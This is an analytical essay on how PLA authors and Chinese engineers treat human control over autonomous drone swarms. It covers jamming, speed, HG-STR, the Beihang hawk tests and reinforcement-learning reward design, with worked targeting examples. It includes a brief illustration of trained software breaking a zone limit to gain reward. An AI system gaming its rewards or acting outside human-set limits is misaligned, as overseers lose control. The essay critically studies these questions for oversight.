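Zhao and Su's examples are much weaker than their claims. One is the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, but people chose that target. Another is a hand-sized attack robot called "Killer Bee", which they believe was displayed at a United Nations conference in November 2017. Their description closely matches the drones in *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film that campaigners against autonomous weapons showed there, and they seem to have mistaken the fictional weapon for a real product. The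 article is useful as evidence of what the navy's newspaper is willing to teach sailors about autonomous attack, but it reveals very little about the navy's capabilities.

Zhao had expressed a similar idea in a 2019 article with You Bitao. According to Iida's summary, the two expected people and machines to move from a "master-servant" relationship to a partnership, with unmanned forces sometimes carrying out missions independently.

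Two other Chinese texts describe autonomous strikes. In a 2024 NUDT simulation by Xu Yibo and colleagues, the munitions exchanged no data and so were not strictly a swarm, which may be why the simulation does not contradict Chen and Stewart. A 2019 article by officers of Unit 66133 describes a swarm that selects its own targets, but it is an essay on tactics, not a study of a working system. Chen and Stewart's finding still describes what most authors emphasise, though some Chinese military authors are clearly willing to write about strikes carried out without a person.

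### Forty-eight drones against mobile launchers

CETC's truck launcher holds 48 drones. Suppose an officer uses one truckload, made up of 8 scouts, 4 jammers and 36 attack drones, to destroy an enemy's mobile air-defence launchers somewhere in an area of 10 by 20 kilometres. At 40 km/h, an air-defence launcher could drive the length of the area in half an hour, so the morning's satellite pictures are no use for aiming.

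The scouts go first. If each flies at 100 km/h and sees a strip 500 metres wide, the eight of them cover the area in half an hour. Their software labels 12 vehicles as launchers. Six are launchers, two are decoys and four are civilian trucks. Suppose also that the officer needs 15 seconds of video to recognise a civilian truck, but cannot recognise the decoys at all.

The officer's part in the attack now depends on what requires approval. The table leaves out detection and the final dive because, in every column, software detects the target and the drones carry out the dive.

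| Step | Approve each strike | Approve a target list | Approve a class and an area | Give the intent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Officer sets the area | Officer sets the area | Officer sets the area | Software decides where to look |
| Identify | Software labels, officer checks | Software labels, officer checks | Software | Software |
| Select the target | Officer | Officer | Officer names the class, software picks the vehicles | Software |
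| Assign a drone | Software proposes, officer can refuse | Software | Software | Software |
| Authorise | Up to 36 times | Once for each of 12 vehicles | Once, before launch | Once, before launch |
| Assess and attack again | Officer approves again | Software, for vehicles on the list | Software | Software |

If the officer approves each strike and the software sends three drones to each of 12 vehicles, the officer has 36 dives to consider, which takes nine minutes at 15 seconds each. Many of these decisions repeat earlier ones, but the repetition is useful because the officer may see a launcher's crew running away after the first drone hits and refuse the next two.

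Approving a list takes 12 decisions, or three minutes. The officer strikes off the four trucks, and the software divides their 12 drones among the eight remaining vehicles. About 27 drones then attack real launchers, compared with 18 if the trucks had stayed on the list, so human approval in this case strengthens the attack as well as sparing the truck drivers. But a launcher can drive two kilometres in those three minutes, so a drone has to follow each vehicle while the officer decides, and its pictures have to reach the officer despite any jamming.

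When the officer approves a class of target and an area, he or she gives one order before launch, to attack any air-defence launcher in the area during the next hour. Nobody looks at the 12 vehicles. The swarm sends 18 drones against launchers, 6 against decoys and 12 against civilian trucks. The officer did not decide to attack any truck, but released software that could not always tell trucks from launchers.

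An officer who gives only the intent might order the swarm to make the area safe for aircraft by dawn. The swarm could attack the launchers, the radars that guide them, or a command post, or it could jam the radars until the aircraft had passed and destroy nothing. It could also attack a truck that it had correctly recognised as civilian, because such trucks can carry spare missiles. Better recognition software would not prevent that attack, because the mistake would be selecting a target that the officer was not prepared to attack.

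Li Jiafu's categories cover both ends of this range. If stepping in means judging a target, Li's "on the loop" would require the officer to approve at least a list of targets. "Outside the loop" corresponds to the last column.

### Authors who keep the judgment with people

Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed 52 articles of PLA writing on artificial intelligence and found human-machine teaming in 34 of them. Most of the writers keep people in command, above all at the strategic level, but give them only limited control over machines at the tactical level. Several refer to Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the "decisive factor" in war. This is a belief about what wins wars, so an officer can hold it and still let a drone choose which vehicle to hit.

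Even the strongest language on human control leaves room for drones to select their own targets. *Intelligent Warfare Will Not Let People Walk Away*, a 2019 article in the survey, calls for commanders at all levels to make decisions personally and issue the combat orders. It says total autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race". But it accepts that autonomous systems might eventually work without human control, and insists only that people decide when and how to use them. A commander who personally sent the 48 drones to hunt launchers in a marked area would probably meet that condition.

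An article on precision strikes in PLA Daily (March 2021) best fits the idea of a person approving a target list. It describes an attack as a sequence of finding and identifying, tracking, striking and assessing, with command running throughout. AI would sort data from sensors and public sources, search it for targets and predict their movements. People would then combine the results with their own thinking and experience to decide which parts of the enemy's command system and which other key targets to strike.

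In a 2019 article summarised by Pollpeter and Kerrigan, Wei Dong and Gao Kai have people finish the targeting before the weapons scout and strike on their own. People can list specific targets in advance if these are bridges or airfields, but for mobile launchers they can only name a class of target and an area. Zhang Yuantao's "bee swarm", which has preset targets, would also need a looser kind of order.

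A July article in PLA Daily (2019) would avoid the problem by redefining the human role. It argues that intelligent weapons do not reduce that role, because some human functions have only moved into the weapon. This is partly true. In the attack on a class and an area, the engineers who trained the recognition software and set its threshold influence what happens to the four trucks more than the officer does. But they made those choices perhaps years earlier, without knowing about this road or this war. If their work counts as human judgment, then every weapon has plenty of it, including one that picks its own targets, and the claim no longer helps to tell the four columns apart.

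The most recent text is a *PLA Daily* article of 17 March 2026 on winning by quantity, which Kevin McCauley analysed for the US Army War College. Its authors rely on Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War in which fighting strength grows with the square of the number of units:

strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

By this rule, 48 drones that arrive together have a strength of 48², or 2,304 times that of one drone. Two waves of 24 have only 2 × 24², or 1,152, so splitting the force in half also halves its strength. The paper adds that drones do not get tired or stressed in a long battle, but it still calls for people to plan objectives and respond to sudden developments.

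Those two wishes can conflict. If an officer approves dives one at a time and each drone attacks as soon as it has permission, the 48 drones lose the benefit of arriving together. McCauley argues more broadly that the PLA's reliance on human control could make its autonomous systems less effective. But loitering munitions can avoid most of the loss by circling until the officer has finished and then diving together, if they have enough fuel and the enemy does not shoot them down first.

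The 2026 article is harder to place on the scale. Planning objectives could mean choosing vehicles, naming a class or stating an intent. Responding to sudden developments is more specific, and it rules out any order, from any column, that nobody can alter after launch.

### Authors who expect machines to take over

A minority of the writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed expect machines to replace people completely over time. They mainly cite the speed and complexity of future war. One, writing in PLA Daily in May 2021, thought that decisions based only on a commander's experience were already too slow for the amount of battlefield data.

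The division between this minority and the other writers is not clear-cut. In their footnotes, Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the same articles by He Lei, Li Minghai and Chai Shan on both sides. They cite He for the view that AI will still need human design and management, and also for the view that autonomous systems will replace people wherever they can. They cite Li and Chai among those who think machines cannot match human ingenuity, but they also cite Li for the prediction that AI will take people "out of the loop" and Chai for the prediction that AI command systems will be quick enough to replace people.

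These writings may be consistent if they mean that people will go on designing weapons and devising strategy after machines have taken over the fighting. Li, who teaches at the PLA's National Defense University, says something similar in the writings that Iida summarises. In Li's account, people for now make the high-level decisions that call for some artistry, while machines do the calculation. Decisions with no human involvement come later, and only if neural networks advance far enough. Li expects such networks to make strategic decisions too, which goes beyond the last column on the scale of the 48 drones because the machine could then supply the intent.

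Chai's definition of swarm operations, from a *PLA Daily* article of July 2019, does not mention people. It describes unmanned platforms that organise themselves, adapt and communicate "under the control of swarm operational algorithms". The omission is only weak evidence that people have no role in target selection, because a definition of how drones cooperate does not have to cover the order that sent them, and so this one is compatible with any of the four columns.

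Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming are more specific about attacks. In December 2019 they predicted that unmanned systems would autonomously search for targets, analyse what they find, tell friend from foe and strike precisely. This is very close to the attack on launchers in a marked area, but in Iida's account they do not explain who sets the class of target or the area. They say these abilities would make joint operations by people and machines more efficient, so they presumably still expect people to give the orders.

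All of these are predictions, and an author who expects machines to take over eventually may still want a person to approve every strike today. Ditter reports that in 2024, specialists at the Academy of Military Sciences called autonomous unmanned platforms the preferred equipment of intelligentized warfare but cautioned that the platforms were not ready to replace most soldiers.

Gao Dongming's name is also on the article with the most detailed division of authority, the one that Yuan Yun, Gao and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Sciences published in April 2019. Besides handing fast tactical decisions to AI, with exceptions for politically sensitive, special or complex cases, they set different rules for the levels above, as Iida's summary shows:

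| Level | What AI could do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Select targets and permit attacks | Direct command in the exceptional cases |
| Campaign | Take over part of planning, assigning duties, selecting targets and allocating resources | The rest of that authority |
| Strategic | Assist | Personnel, when to start and end combat, weapons that could cause mass casualties, and the final decision |

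Target selection appears at two levels and probably means something different at each. At the campaign level, it could mean deciding to attack air-defence launchers before airfields. At the tactical level, it would mean choosing one launcher on a particular road. Under this scheme, AI could help choose the type of target as well as find individual targets of that type.

Yuan and co-authors make exceptions for some situations, including complex environments, where a person should keep direct command. The 48 drones' hunt for vehicles on roads with civilian traffic seems to qualify, so a person would have to approve each strike or at least the target list. But Yuan and co-authors do not say how complex an environment has to be, and a commander who wanted a faster attack could decide that this one was simple enough.

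## The argument from jamming

An officer can approve a drone's attack only if the drone can send a picture and receive an answer. PLA authors and Chinese engineers who want more autonomous swarms often start from the danger that an enemy will break this connection. Pieced together from several of their texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. A capable enemy will jam or deceive the swarm's radio links and its satellite navigation.
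2. A swarm that needs its operator will then fail.
3. So the swarm must be able to finish its task alone.

The argument's weak point is the word "task", which could mean choosing new targets or only flying on to targets that a person has already approved.

### What PLA authors expect from an enemy

Much of the evidence that jamming works comes from the war in Ukraine. Ditter summarises a 2023 article in Norinco's magazine *Small Arms* that calls a Russian electromagnetic gun the most successful of the new anti-drone weapons. According to the article, the gun suppresses mobile phone signals and American, Russian, European and Chinese satellite navigation. Switching to China's Beidou satellites would therefore not protect a PLA drone.

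Chinese plans for defeating other countries' swarms also rely on jamming. In May 2024 Xie Weipeng and co-authors published one in the journal of the CETC institute that had tested the truck launcher in 2020. The defenders start jamming the swarm's links to ground stations and between drones when it is 200 kilometres from its target. In the last five kilometres, they add smokescreens and false targets that look real to infrared sensors and radar. A swarm flying at 100 km/h would be jammed for two hours. A Feidao-5 flying at that speed for 55 minutes would cover about 92 kilometres, so it would have to take off inside the jammed zone.

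Zhang Yan and Wang Le stated the second premise in 2021, when they objected to central control because cutting the link to the ground disables every drone in the swarm. CETC's engineers came close to the conclusion in 2026, when they said that Atlas drones can complete a mission with "zero signal". Zhao and Su, writing in the navy's newspaper, also want drones that act without control from the rear, but mainly because a target may disappear before an order arrives.

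### The operator's link and the links between drones

In 2018 Li Jiafu argued that a swarm needs only a narrow window of spectrum for its own traffic. A 2023 Chinese paper on countering swarms, which Ditter quotes, describes a swarm with blocked communication as "limited or even useless". The two claims are compatible, because Li's is about how hard the links are to block, not what happens to the swarm if they are blocked.

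Distance gives Li's argument some support. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so at the drone's receiver

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ sender's power) × (distance to sender ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose a drone flies towards a jammer beside its target. The operator is 70 kilometres from the jammer, the nearest other drone is always 500 metres away, and all transmitters are equally powerful.

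| Drone's distance from the jammer | Jamming compared with the operator's signal | Jamming compared with the neighbour's signal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 6 times as strong | 1/1,600 as strong |
| 2 km | about 1,150 times as strong | 1/16 as strong |
| 500 m | about 19,000 times as strong | Equally strong |

A real jammer would probably be much more powerful than a small drone's radio. With 100 times the power, it would match the neighbour's signal at five kilometres. The operator's link would still fail long before the links between drones, so the swarm could keep coordinating for some time after its operator lost control.

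Jamming acts on the receiver, so this jammer interferes less with the pictures sent back to the operator, who is 70 kilometres from the jammer. An officer might watch the swarm approach a bus but be unable to call it off.

Links between drones can also break without enemy action. Yang, Du and colleagues point out in *A Spatiotemporal Graph Reasoning Approach for Pursuit-Evasion Game With Communication Limits* that drones need reliable communication to surround a fleeing target, and that dense city buildings can block their signals.

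Li's narrow window could also help keep a person involved. Video needs a wide channel, but a still picture of 20 kilobytes would take only 16 seconds to send over a link that carries 10 kilobits a second, and the officer's yes or no would take a fraction of a second. About ten relay drones, five kilometres apart, could carry the picture and the reply along a 50-kilometre route. Because the relays would be farther apart than the drones in the swarm, their links would be easier to jam than the swarm's internal links, but much harder to jam than a single link over the whole distance.

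The Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield* reports that Chinese strategists who study Ukraine call for fibre-optic guidance as protection against jamming. The drone unwinds a thin fibre behind it, which carries pictures and orders that jammers cannot block. Two hundred drones on separate fibres would be hard to manage, but one drone on a fibre could relay an officer's orders to its neighbours by radio. These strategists evidently accept the premise about jamming without concluding that the operator must be removed.

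### Searching under interference

In the January 2026 broadcast, Xiang Xiaojia of NUDT said that researchers had developed an anti-jamming algorithm and tested it under electromagnetic interference. NDTV reports that drones with this software can plan their own flight paths and keep searching an area as a swarm even when an enemy interferes with them.

This claim is about a test, so it is stronger evidence than an essay on future war, but it covers only flying and searching. NDTV's account does not specify whether the interference affected the operator's link, the links between drones or satellite navigation. It lists strikes among the swarm's tasks but does not connect them to the interference test. If the operator's link was down and the search found a missile launcher, the drones could have attacked it, followed it, or stored its position until they could report it.

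The human role depends partly on navigation, because an officer often limits a swarm by drawing an area on a map. A drone without satellite navigation has to estimate its position from its own movements or from landmarks. If its speed estimate is wrong by one metre per second, its position estimate will be wrong by 600 metres after ten minutes. A false navigation signal could make the whole swarm misplace the area by several kilometres, perhaps onto a village. The drones would then stay inside the misplaced area and attack vehicles that the officer had meant to exclude.

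### HG-STR and the 100 percent kill rate

A team led from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an published the best-known Chinese research on this problem in May 2026. *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations* (Zhang Dong, Fu Jinbo et al., 2026) presents a method called Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning (HG-STR).

Each drone builds a graph, which maps the relationships among drones, moving targets and areas to search. According to IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns*, a drone's entry includes its position, speed, remaining ammunition and earlier assignments, and a target's entry includes its location and how much more damage would destroy it.

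The software then works through several steps:

- It updates the graph with what the drone sees and with any messages that get through.
- A memory carries earlier observations forward, so a target stays in the graph when the drone loses sight of it.
- A learned filter picks out the most useful messages from other drones, which helps when only a few arrive.
- The software chooses an entry from the graph for the drone to deal with, and decides how much of its resources to commit.
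- A lower layer carries out the decision.

In the test that IBTimes UK describes, ten drones searched an area of 100 by 100 kilometres and found and destroyed every assigned target, which is the source of the "100 percent kill rate" in the headlines. Each decision took 6.6 milliseconds.

The paper's abstract does not mention that figure. It reports that HG-STR raised the task completion rate by 37.14 percent over traditional rule-based software. If HG-STR completed every task, the older software completed about 73 percent if the gain is relative, or about 63 percent if it is in percentage points. The abstract also compares HG-STR with global optimisation of the whole swarm's plan, but claims only a gain in speed, from seconds to milliseconds, so the slower method may have destroyed just as many targets.

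HG-STR still succeeded 94 percent of the time with a very short radio range. This is the most relevant result for the argument from jamming, and it is impressive because many swarm methods depend on good links. It also suggests that HG-STR did not keep its perfect score in the worst conditions, although "kill rate" and "task success" may measure different things.

DroneXL objects that a perfect score reflects the simulator as much as the software. The score is also a poor measure of target selection, because a kill rate is the share of enemy targets destroyed and leaves out everything else the drones hit. With enough ammunition, a swarm that attacked every vehicle in the area would also score 100 percent. The graph has no category for civilian vehicles, so a bus would have to be left out or listed as a target.

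News accounts also differ on how much the swarm decides. IBTimes UK writes of "assigned" and "designated" targets, while SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026) calls the entries in the graph "potential targets". The drones have to search, so they presumably do not know where all the targets are at the start. But the abstract does not describe the drones deciding whether an object is hostile, and in the simulation that seems to have been decided before takeoff.

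Theatrum Belli's *Des chercheurs chinois publient un algorithme* explains that the order to "find and kill them all" came from an anonymous defence expert in Beijing who had no part in the study and was describing what such technology might lead to. IBTimes UK wrongly presents a similar order as the study's own claim.

The team's next goals are test flights using small onboard computers and, according to SOFX, better handling of delayed signals and corrupted data. The second goal matters because an enemy can feed a swarm false data as well as jam its signals. Drones can rely on memory when they receive nothing, but they may also store a false launcher position in that memory.

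Even a flawless result would not prove that the operator must be removed, because the communication limits in the abstract concern the network among the drones, and the abstract describes no role for an operator whose link could fail. A direct test of the argument would be to run the same mission with a swarm that attacks only approved targets, and count how many enemy vehicles escape and how many civilian vehicles survive.

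### What a swarm can do when the link fails

The hunt for mobile launchers with 48 drones illustrates a possible result of such a comparison. The swarm's software has labelled 12 vehicles as launchers, and the officer has checked six of them when the link fails. Suppose the officer has approved three launchers and a decoy and rejected two civilian trucks. The six unchecked vehicles are also three launchers, a decoy and two trucks.

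| What the swarm does next | Launchers attacked | Decoys attacked | Trucks attacked | Who selects the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns home | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| Circles until the link returns | 0 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 0 | The officer, if the link returns in time |
| Continues against approved targets | 3 | 1 | 0 | The officer |
| Chooses new targets as well | 6 | 2 | 2 | The officer for four vehicles, software for six |

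Only the last option takes target selection away from the officer. Compared with continuing against approved targets, it destroys up to three more launchers but also attacks two civilian trucks. Any launchers that survive could shoot down the aircraft that follow, so a PLA commander might accept the risk to the trucks. Jamming does not settle whether destroying the launchers is worth that risk, so the commander would still have to make that judgment.

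The argument from jamming is strongest against having a swarm return home or circle when it loses contact. An enemy who knew that the swarm would turn back could defeat it by leaving a jammer on. Continuing against approved targets avoids this problem, because the approval is already on board and software that tracks a marked vehicle does not need the operator's link for the final dive. This option works less well if the link fails before the swarm finds anything, because it then has no approved target to attack.

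An officer could plan for that too. A jammer gives away its position by transmitting, so the officer could approve attacks on jammers as a class before launch and have the swarm attack them first. Software would still pick the individual transmitter, and a decoy might fool it, but few civilian vehicles would resemble a jammer. Once the jammer was destroyed, the officer might be able to judge the remaining vehicles.

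The Chinese texts differ on what drones should do when they lose communication. Zhang Yuantao's "bee swarm" would continue against approved targets, since planners choose them beforehand. In the simulation by NUDT's Xu Yibo and colleagues, munitions without any communication find and attack moving vehicles. Zhao and Su openly want drones to attack targets that appear after launch. In their published remarks, Xiang and CETC's engineers do not say what their drones do about a new target once the link has failed, nor do they mention returning home or circling.

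A drone that chooses new targets can still be confined to an area chosen by a person. In an example from outside China, Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone selected and bombed a target while relying on a map drawn by a person. Under jamming, such a map confines the drone only as accurately as the drone can navigate.

Li Jiafu's categories leave a gap when jamming cuts the link. A swarm "on the loop" needs a person to step in for a strike, so without the link it can search but not attack. If its software then switched to "outside the loop", an enemy could remove that person from the decision by turning on a jammer. To prevent that, the commander would have to decide before launch whether the swarm may make the switch.

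In their 2019 article, Yuan Yun and co-authors call for people to keep direct command where the environment is complex, and PLA writers commonly call heavy jamming a "complex electromagnetic environment". If the article's use of "complex" covers jamming, a person would have to command the drones directly just when they are hardest to reach.

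## Swarm against swarm, and the argument from speed

Even if communications links were not jammed, the PLA authors most concerned with speed would still worry about human delay. In April 2019, for example, Yuan Yun and co-authors explained the shift of tactical command to AI by pointing to machines' faster reactions. This argument is strongest when two swarms fight each other, because neither side then has to wait for a person.

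### Why Chinese writers expect swarms to meet

Chinese engineers study combat between swarms as a separate subject, usually with a red side and a blue side. *UAV Swarm Air-Ground Engagement Model* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls swarm warfare an emerging form of combat and contests between swarms an important direction for research. *A Bio-Inspired Decision-Making Method of UAV Swarm for Attack-Defense Confrontation* (Chi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes an urgent demand for swarms that can attack an opponent and defend against it.

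In October 2024 a group of Chinese military theorists predicted a style of war "based on algorithms", with unmanned systems as the main force and swarms as the main way of fighting. The Wall Street Journal quoted them in a January 2026 article on animal-inspired swarms, which is retold in Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*. If both sides fight this way, their swarms will meet in combat.

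Cost is another reason to expect swarms to be used against swarms. A ship carries a limited number of interceptor missiles, and an attacker can send more cheap drones than the ship has missiles. Defending drones could be just as cheap and numerous.

The PLA's publicized training looks more conventional. In the navy exercise of January 2026, the opposing force's drones came in waves at very low altitude, and the defenders used shipborne missiles and other interception systems. Morris and colleagues also describe Norinco's Hurricane 3000, a truck-mounted microwave weapon against small drones and swarms. The company claims a range of three kilometres and says the weapon can work alongside lasers and artillery. So the PLA has other ways to stop a swarm, and combat between swarms is still mostly a subject for research papers. Defenders have little time whatever they use, though, since a drone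 flying at 180 km/h crosses the microwave weapon's range in one minute.

### Forty-eight decisions in a minute

Engineers treat speed as a software requirement. In *Research on the multiple unmanned aerial vehicle swarm confrontation strategy*, Jia, Jiao and colleagues (2024) write that real combat requires drones to respond to changes efficiently and in real time. Military authors also compare machines with people, as did the *PLA Daily* writer of May 2021 who considered commanders' experience too slow. The combined argument is that swarms will fight each other in seconds, nobody can judge targets that quickly, and machines must therefore decide.

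Suppose 48 drones, one truckload from CETC's launcher, approach a ship at 180 km/h. The officer on board needs 15 seconds for each decision.

| Ship detects the drones at | Time until they arrive | Time per drone if the officer approves each interception | Time left after one decision about the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 20 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 3 km | 1 minute | 1.25 seconds | 45 seconds |
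| 12 km | 4 minutes | 5 seconds | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
| 36 km | 12 minutes | 15 seconds | 11 minutes 45 seconds |

The officer would have one minute for 48 interceptions and would finish four before the drones arrived. Detecting the drones earlier would give the officer more time, but attackers can fly low to prevent that, as the opposing force did in the January exercise.

"Decide" covers both whether to fight the approaching group and which interceptor should go after which drone. Only the assignment of interceptors requires 48 separate choices, and software can make those far faster than people. The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument against having a person approve every interception, but a weak one against having a person decide whether to fight.

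*Unmanned aerial vehicle swarm confrontation method*, a Chinese patent application by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, suggests a level in between. The method uses radar to locate an enemy swarm's drones in three dimensions and a clustering algorithm to sort them. At a detection range of three kilometres, if the software found three clusters among the 48 drones, an officer could judge each cluster and still have 15 seconds left. But a cluster based on position could include one of the defender's own drones if it was flying home through the enemy formation.

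### The hawks and doves of Beihang University

The best-known Chinese example of a fight too fast for people is from Beihang University. Its engineers programmed defending drones to hunt like hawks, which pick out the most vulnerable prey, and attacking drones to evade like pigeons. In a test with five drones on each side, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The work received a patent in April 2024, according to Inbox.lv's account of the Journal's report.

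DroneXL calls the losing side doves, which is only a difference in translation, since Chinese uses the same word for doves and pigeons. More importantly, its photo caption describes the hawks as attack drones. In the Journal's account they were defending, so the test is evidence about stopping drones, not about a swarm that hunts for vehicles or people.

The test was probably a simulation. Neither account mentions real aircraft or a test range, and DroneXL refers to "simulated hawks". Duan Haibin, the Beihang professor who led the hawk and pigeon work, had tested a similar idea in simulation before. He is listed as an inventor on an earlier Beihang University patent, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), which describes a MATLAB simulation, apparently with 50 drones on each side. The blue drones search for a red base and attack it, while the red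 drones try to intercept them.

It is also doubtful whether the hawks learned their tactics, although the news reports say that engineers "trained" them. The 2021 patent uses game theory. Its software works out a payoff matrix, which sets out how well each tactic does against each of the opponent's tactics. In this invented example, the numbers are the percentage of attackers that the defenders stop:

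| | Attackers fly straight at the base | Attackers lure the defenders away |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders chase | 80 | 20 |
| Defenders stay near the base | 50 | 70 |

If the defenders always stay near the base, the attackers will fly straight at it and half will get through. If the defenders chase one time in four, at random, they stop 57.5 percent of the attackers on average, whichever tactic the attackers choose. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and the 2021 patent includes a step that calculates one for each side. The choice is random so that the enemy cannot predict and exploit it, but this also means that an officer who releases such a swarm can know the odds but not what the swarm will do next.

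*Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (Ruan, Sun and colleagues, 2023), another paper from Duan's group, also bases its tactics on game theory. It maps the "victory zone", the region in which a side can win, from the time needed for an interception. Such a map could help an officer decide before a fight, by showing how far from the base the swarm needs permission to intercept. Tong, Duan and Wei (2024) added a method for dividing drones into groups and assigning their tasks in a hawk-and-dove contest. This is target assignment again, because the opposing drones are enemies from the start.

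The fight lasted 5.3 seconds, but an officer can have much longer than that to authorise it. If two groups of drones approach each other at a combined speed of 100 metres a second, they cover 530 metres in 5.3 seconds. An officer who detects the attackers five kilometres away therefore has about 45 seconds before the fight begins.

eWeek's *China’s Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs* describes weapons from this kind of research as able to operate with minimal human input. The hawk test is poor evidence of that. Five seconds is too short for anyone to intervene, so the test cannot show whether the hawks would have needed a person's permission to start.

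### How software learns to fight

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents learn together, usually in a simulator. *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian institution.

The state is the full situation in the simulator at one moment. Each aircraft observes part of it, including its own position, speed and remaining missiles, the distance and direction to allies and detected enemies, and any incoming missile. An action is one of 12 commands: hold course, turn 30 or 60 degrees to either side, climb, dive, speed up, slow down, weave, turn to evade a missile, or launch a missile at the designated target. An autopilot converts each manoeuvre into a flight path. The reward is a score that rises when the team destroys an enemy or wins and falls when it loses an aircraft or the fight.

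At first the software chooses its commands more or less at random. Over many simulated fights, it becomes more likely to choose commands that led to higher scores. The result is a policy, a rule for turning what an aircraft observes into a command.

All the aircraft share one policy during training. A second program, the critic, uses data from the whole simulated battlefield to predict the score. If it predicts 40 points and the aircraft go on to score 55, the software makes their recent commands more likely. A limit keeps any single fight from changing the policy too much. With a 20 percent limit, for instance, if a command's probability starts at 0.10, raising it above 0.12 in one update would bring no further gain.

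Engineers call this arrangement "centralised training with decentralised execution". After training they remove the critic, and each aircraft runs its own copy of the policy on its own observations. In principle the team can then fight without a central computer or a link to an officer. Liu and colleagues write that their aircraft rely strictly on local observations, but their formula for assigning roles also uses the state of the whole battlefield and a summary of the team. Real aircraft would presumably need data links to share that information, and jamming could still disrupt those links.

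The roles also complicate human command. The software assigns the "leader" and "supporter" roles and can change them only at fixed intervals, so that aircraft do not keep switching. An officer who wanted to send an order through the leader would first have to know which aircraft was leading at that moment.

Liu and colleagues report that the software won 87 percent of its simulated fights, significantly more than other multi-agent learning methods. At that rate, a team would have about a one in four chance of winning ten fights in a row.

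When drones share a team reward, it can be hard to work out which one earned it. In *UAV swarm adversarial game method with a counterfactual baseline*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare what a drone did with what it might have done instead. Suppose the critic estimates a team score of 8 when one drone attacks, and an average of 5 across that drone's possible actions. The drone receives credit for the difference of 3. A drone circling too far away to change the result receives no credit.

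The same calculation could train drones to avoid mistakes such as hitting a bus, but an engineer would first have to add buses, and a penalty for hitting one, to the simulator. The penalty would then count against the drone that attacked the bus, not equally against the whole swarm.

### What people fix in advance

Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, show how much of a tactic depends on a few numbers that people choose. Their reward is

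reward = 0.3 × result + 0.4 × advantage + 0.3 × threat

The result is +1,000 for victory, −1,000 for defeat, and 0 until the fight ends. The threat term takes points away when an enemy missile is near. The advantage term is

advantage = (1 − angle ÷ 180°) × e^(−distance ÷ D)

where the angle is between the aircraft's direction of flight and the line to the enemy, and D is a typical combat distance. An aircraft that flies straight at an enemy half that distance away earns 0.4 × 0.61, or about 0.24 points, at each step. If it flies at right angles to that line, it earns half as much.

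Victory is worth 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 points. An aircraft earns at most 0.4 points per step for holding an advantage, so it would have to hold one for at least 750 steps to earn as much as one victory (ignoring the discount that the software applies to later rewards). The team gets the same 300 points whether it loses no aircraft or nearly all of them. That might suit a swarm of cheap drones, but a commander of expensive aircraft would probably want to change it. Liu and colleagues take points away for each aircraft the team loses.

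Li, Liu and Gao chose the three weights by experience and kept them fixed. Wang, Guo and colleagues let the weights change with battlefield conditions in their 2021 model of drones fighting ground forces. In that model, a person writes the formula that changes the weights, but may not know in advance which aim the swarm will favour an hour into a battle.

Neither reward includes a penalty for attacking something that is not an enemy, and the lists of commands don't include asking a person for permission. An engineer could make the launch command wait for an officer's approval, but would have to include that delay in the training. A jet flying at 300 metres a second covers 600 metres during a two-second wait, so software trained to fire without delay might time its shots badly.

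Limits on where the aircraft may fly can also be weaker than they look. Liu and colleagues deduct points whenever an aircraft is outside its permitted zone. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and destroying an enemy earns 10. An aircraft that leaves the zone for three steps to destroy an enemy nets 7 points, so the software learns to break the rule whenever doing so raises its score. A larger penalty would make this rarer, but a commander who wants a firm limit would need the autopilot to refuse any command that takes the aircraft out of the zone. If the edge of the zone is a national border, a firm limit could matter more than the win rate.

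### What the simulations leave out

In Liu and colleagues' simulator, every object an aircraft can observe is itself, an ally, an enemy or a missile. The software receives these labels as facts, with no estimate of how likely they are to be right. The simulator includes no airliners and no friendly drones with broken transmitters. The software never had to work out which targets were legitimate, so the 87 percent win rate is no better evidence that software can do this than HG-STR's perfect kill rate.

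The simulated physics can be very simple. *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster target defense method based on deep reinforcement learning*, a patent, places ten drones in a two-dimensional world of 200 by 200 units, where the defended object always moves right at the same speed. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) applied for a patent on a more elaborate training simulator on behalf of a research institute of the company Aerospace Jiangnan. It includes abstract models of drones, detection equipment and six types of interceptor. It also has a module for human-machine interaction, so engineers could train software alongside a person, though they might not have that person approve interceptions.

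The opponents are also simulated. Li, Liu and Gao warn that software trained against fixed opponents learns to beat them but may do badly against unfamiliar or more aggressive ones. They therefore use a growing pool of opponents, starting with an expert program from their own laboratory and adding versions of the learning software once these can beat the expert often enough. Every 20 training fights, they also create five altered copies of the software's current policy and test each in ten rounds. If the best copy scores clearly higher than the current policy, they blend it into that policy. With these changes, the software won more often than the standard method.

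A pool like this is better than one scripted enemy, but all its members come from the same laboratory and share the same simulated physics. A real enemy would look for habits to exploit. If it knew that the hawks target the most vulnerable aircraft, for example, it could send a few slow, damaged-looking drones as bait and fly the rest past while the hawks were busy.

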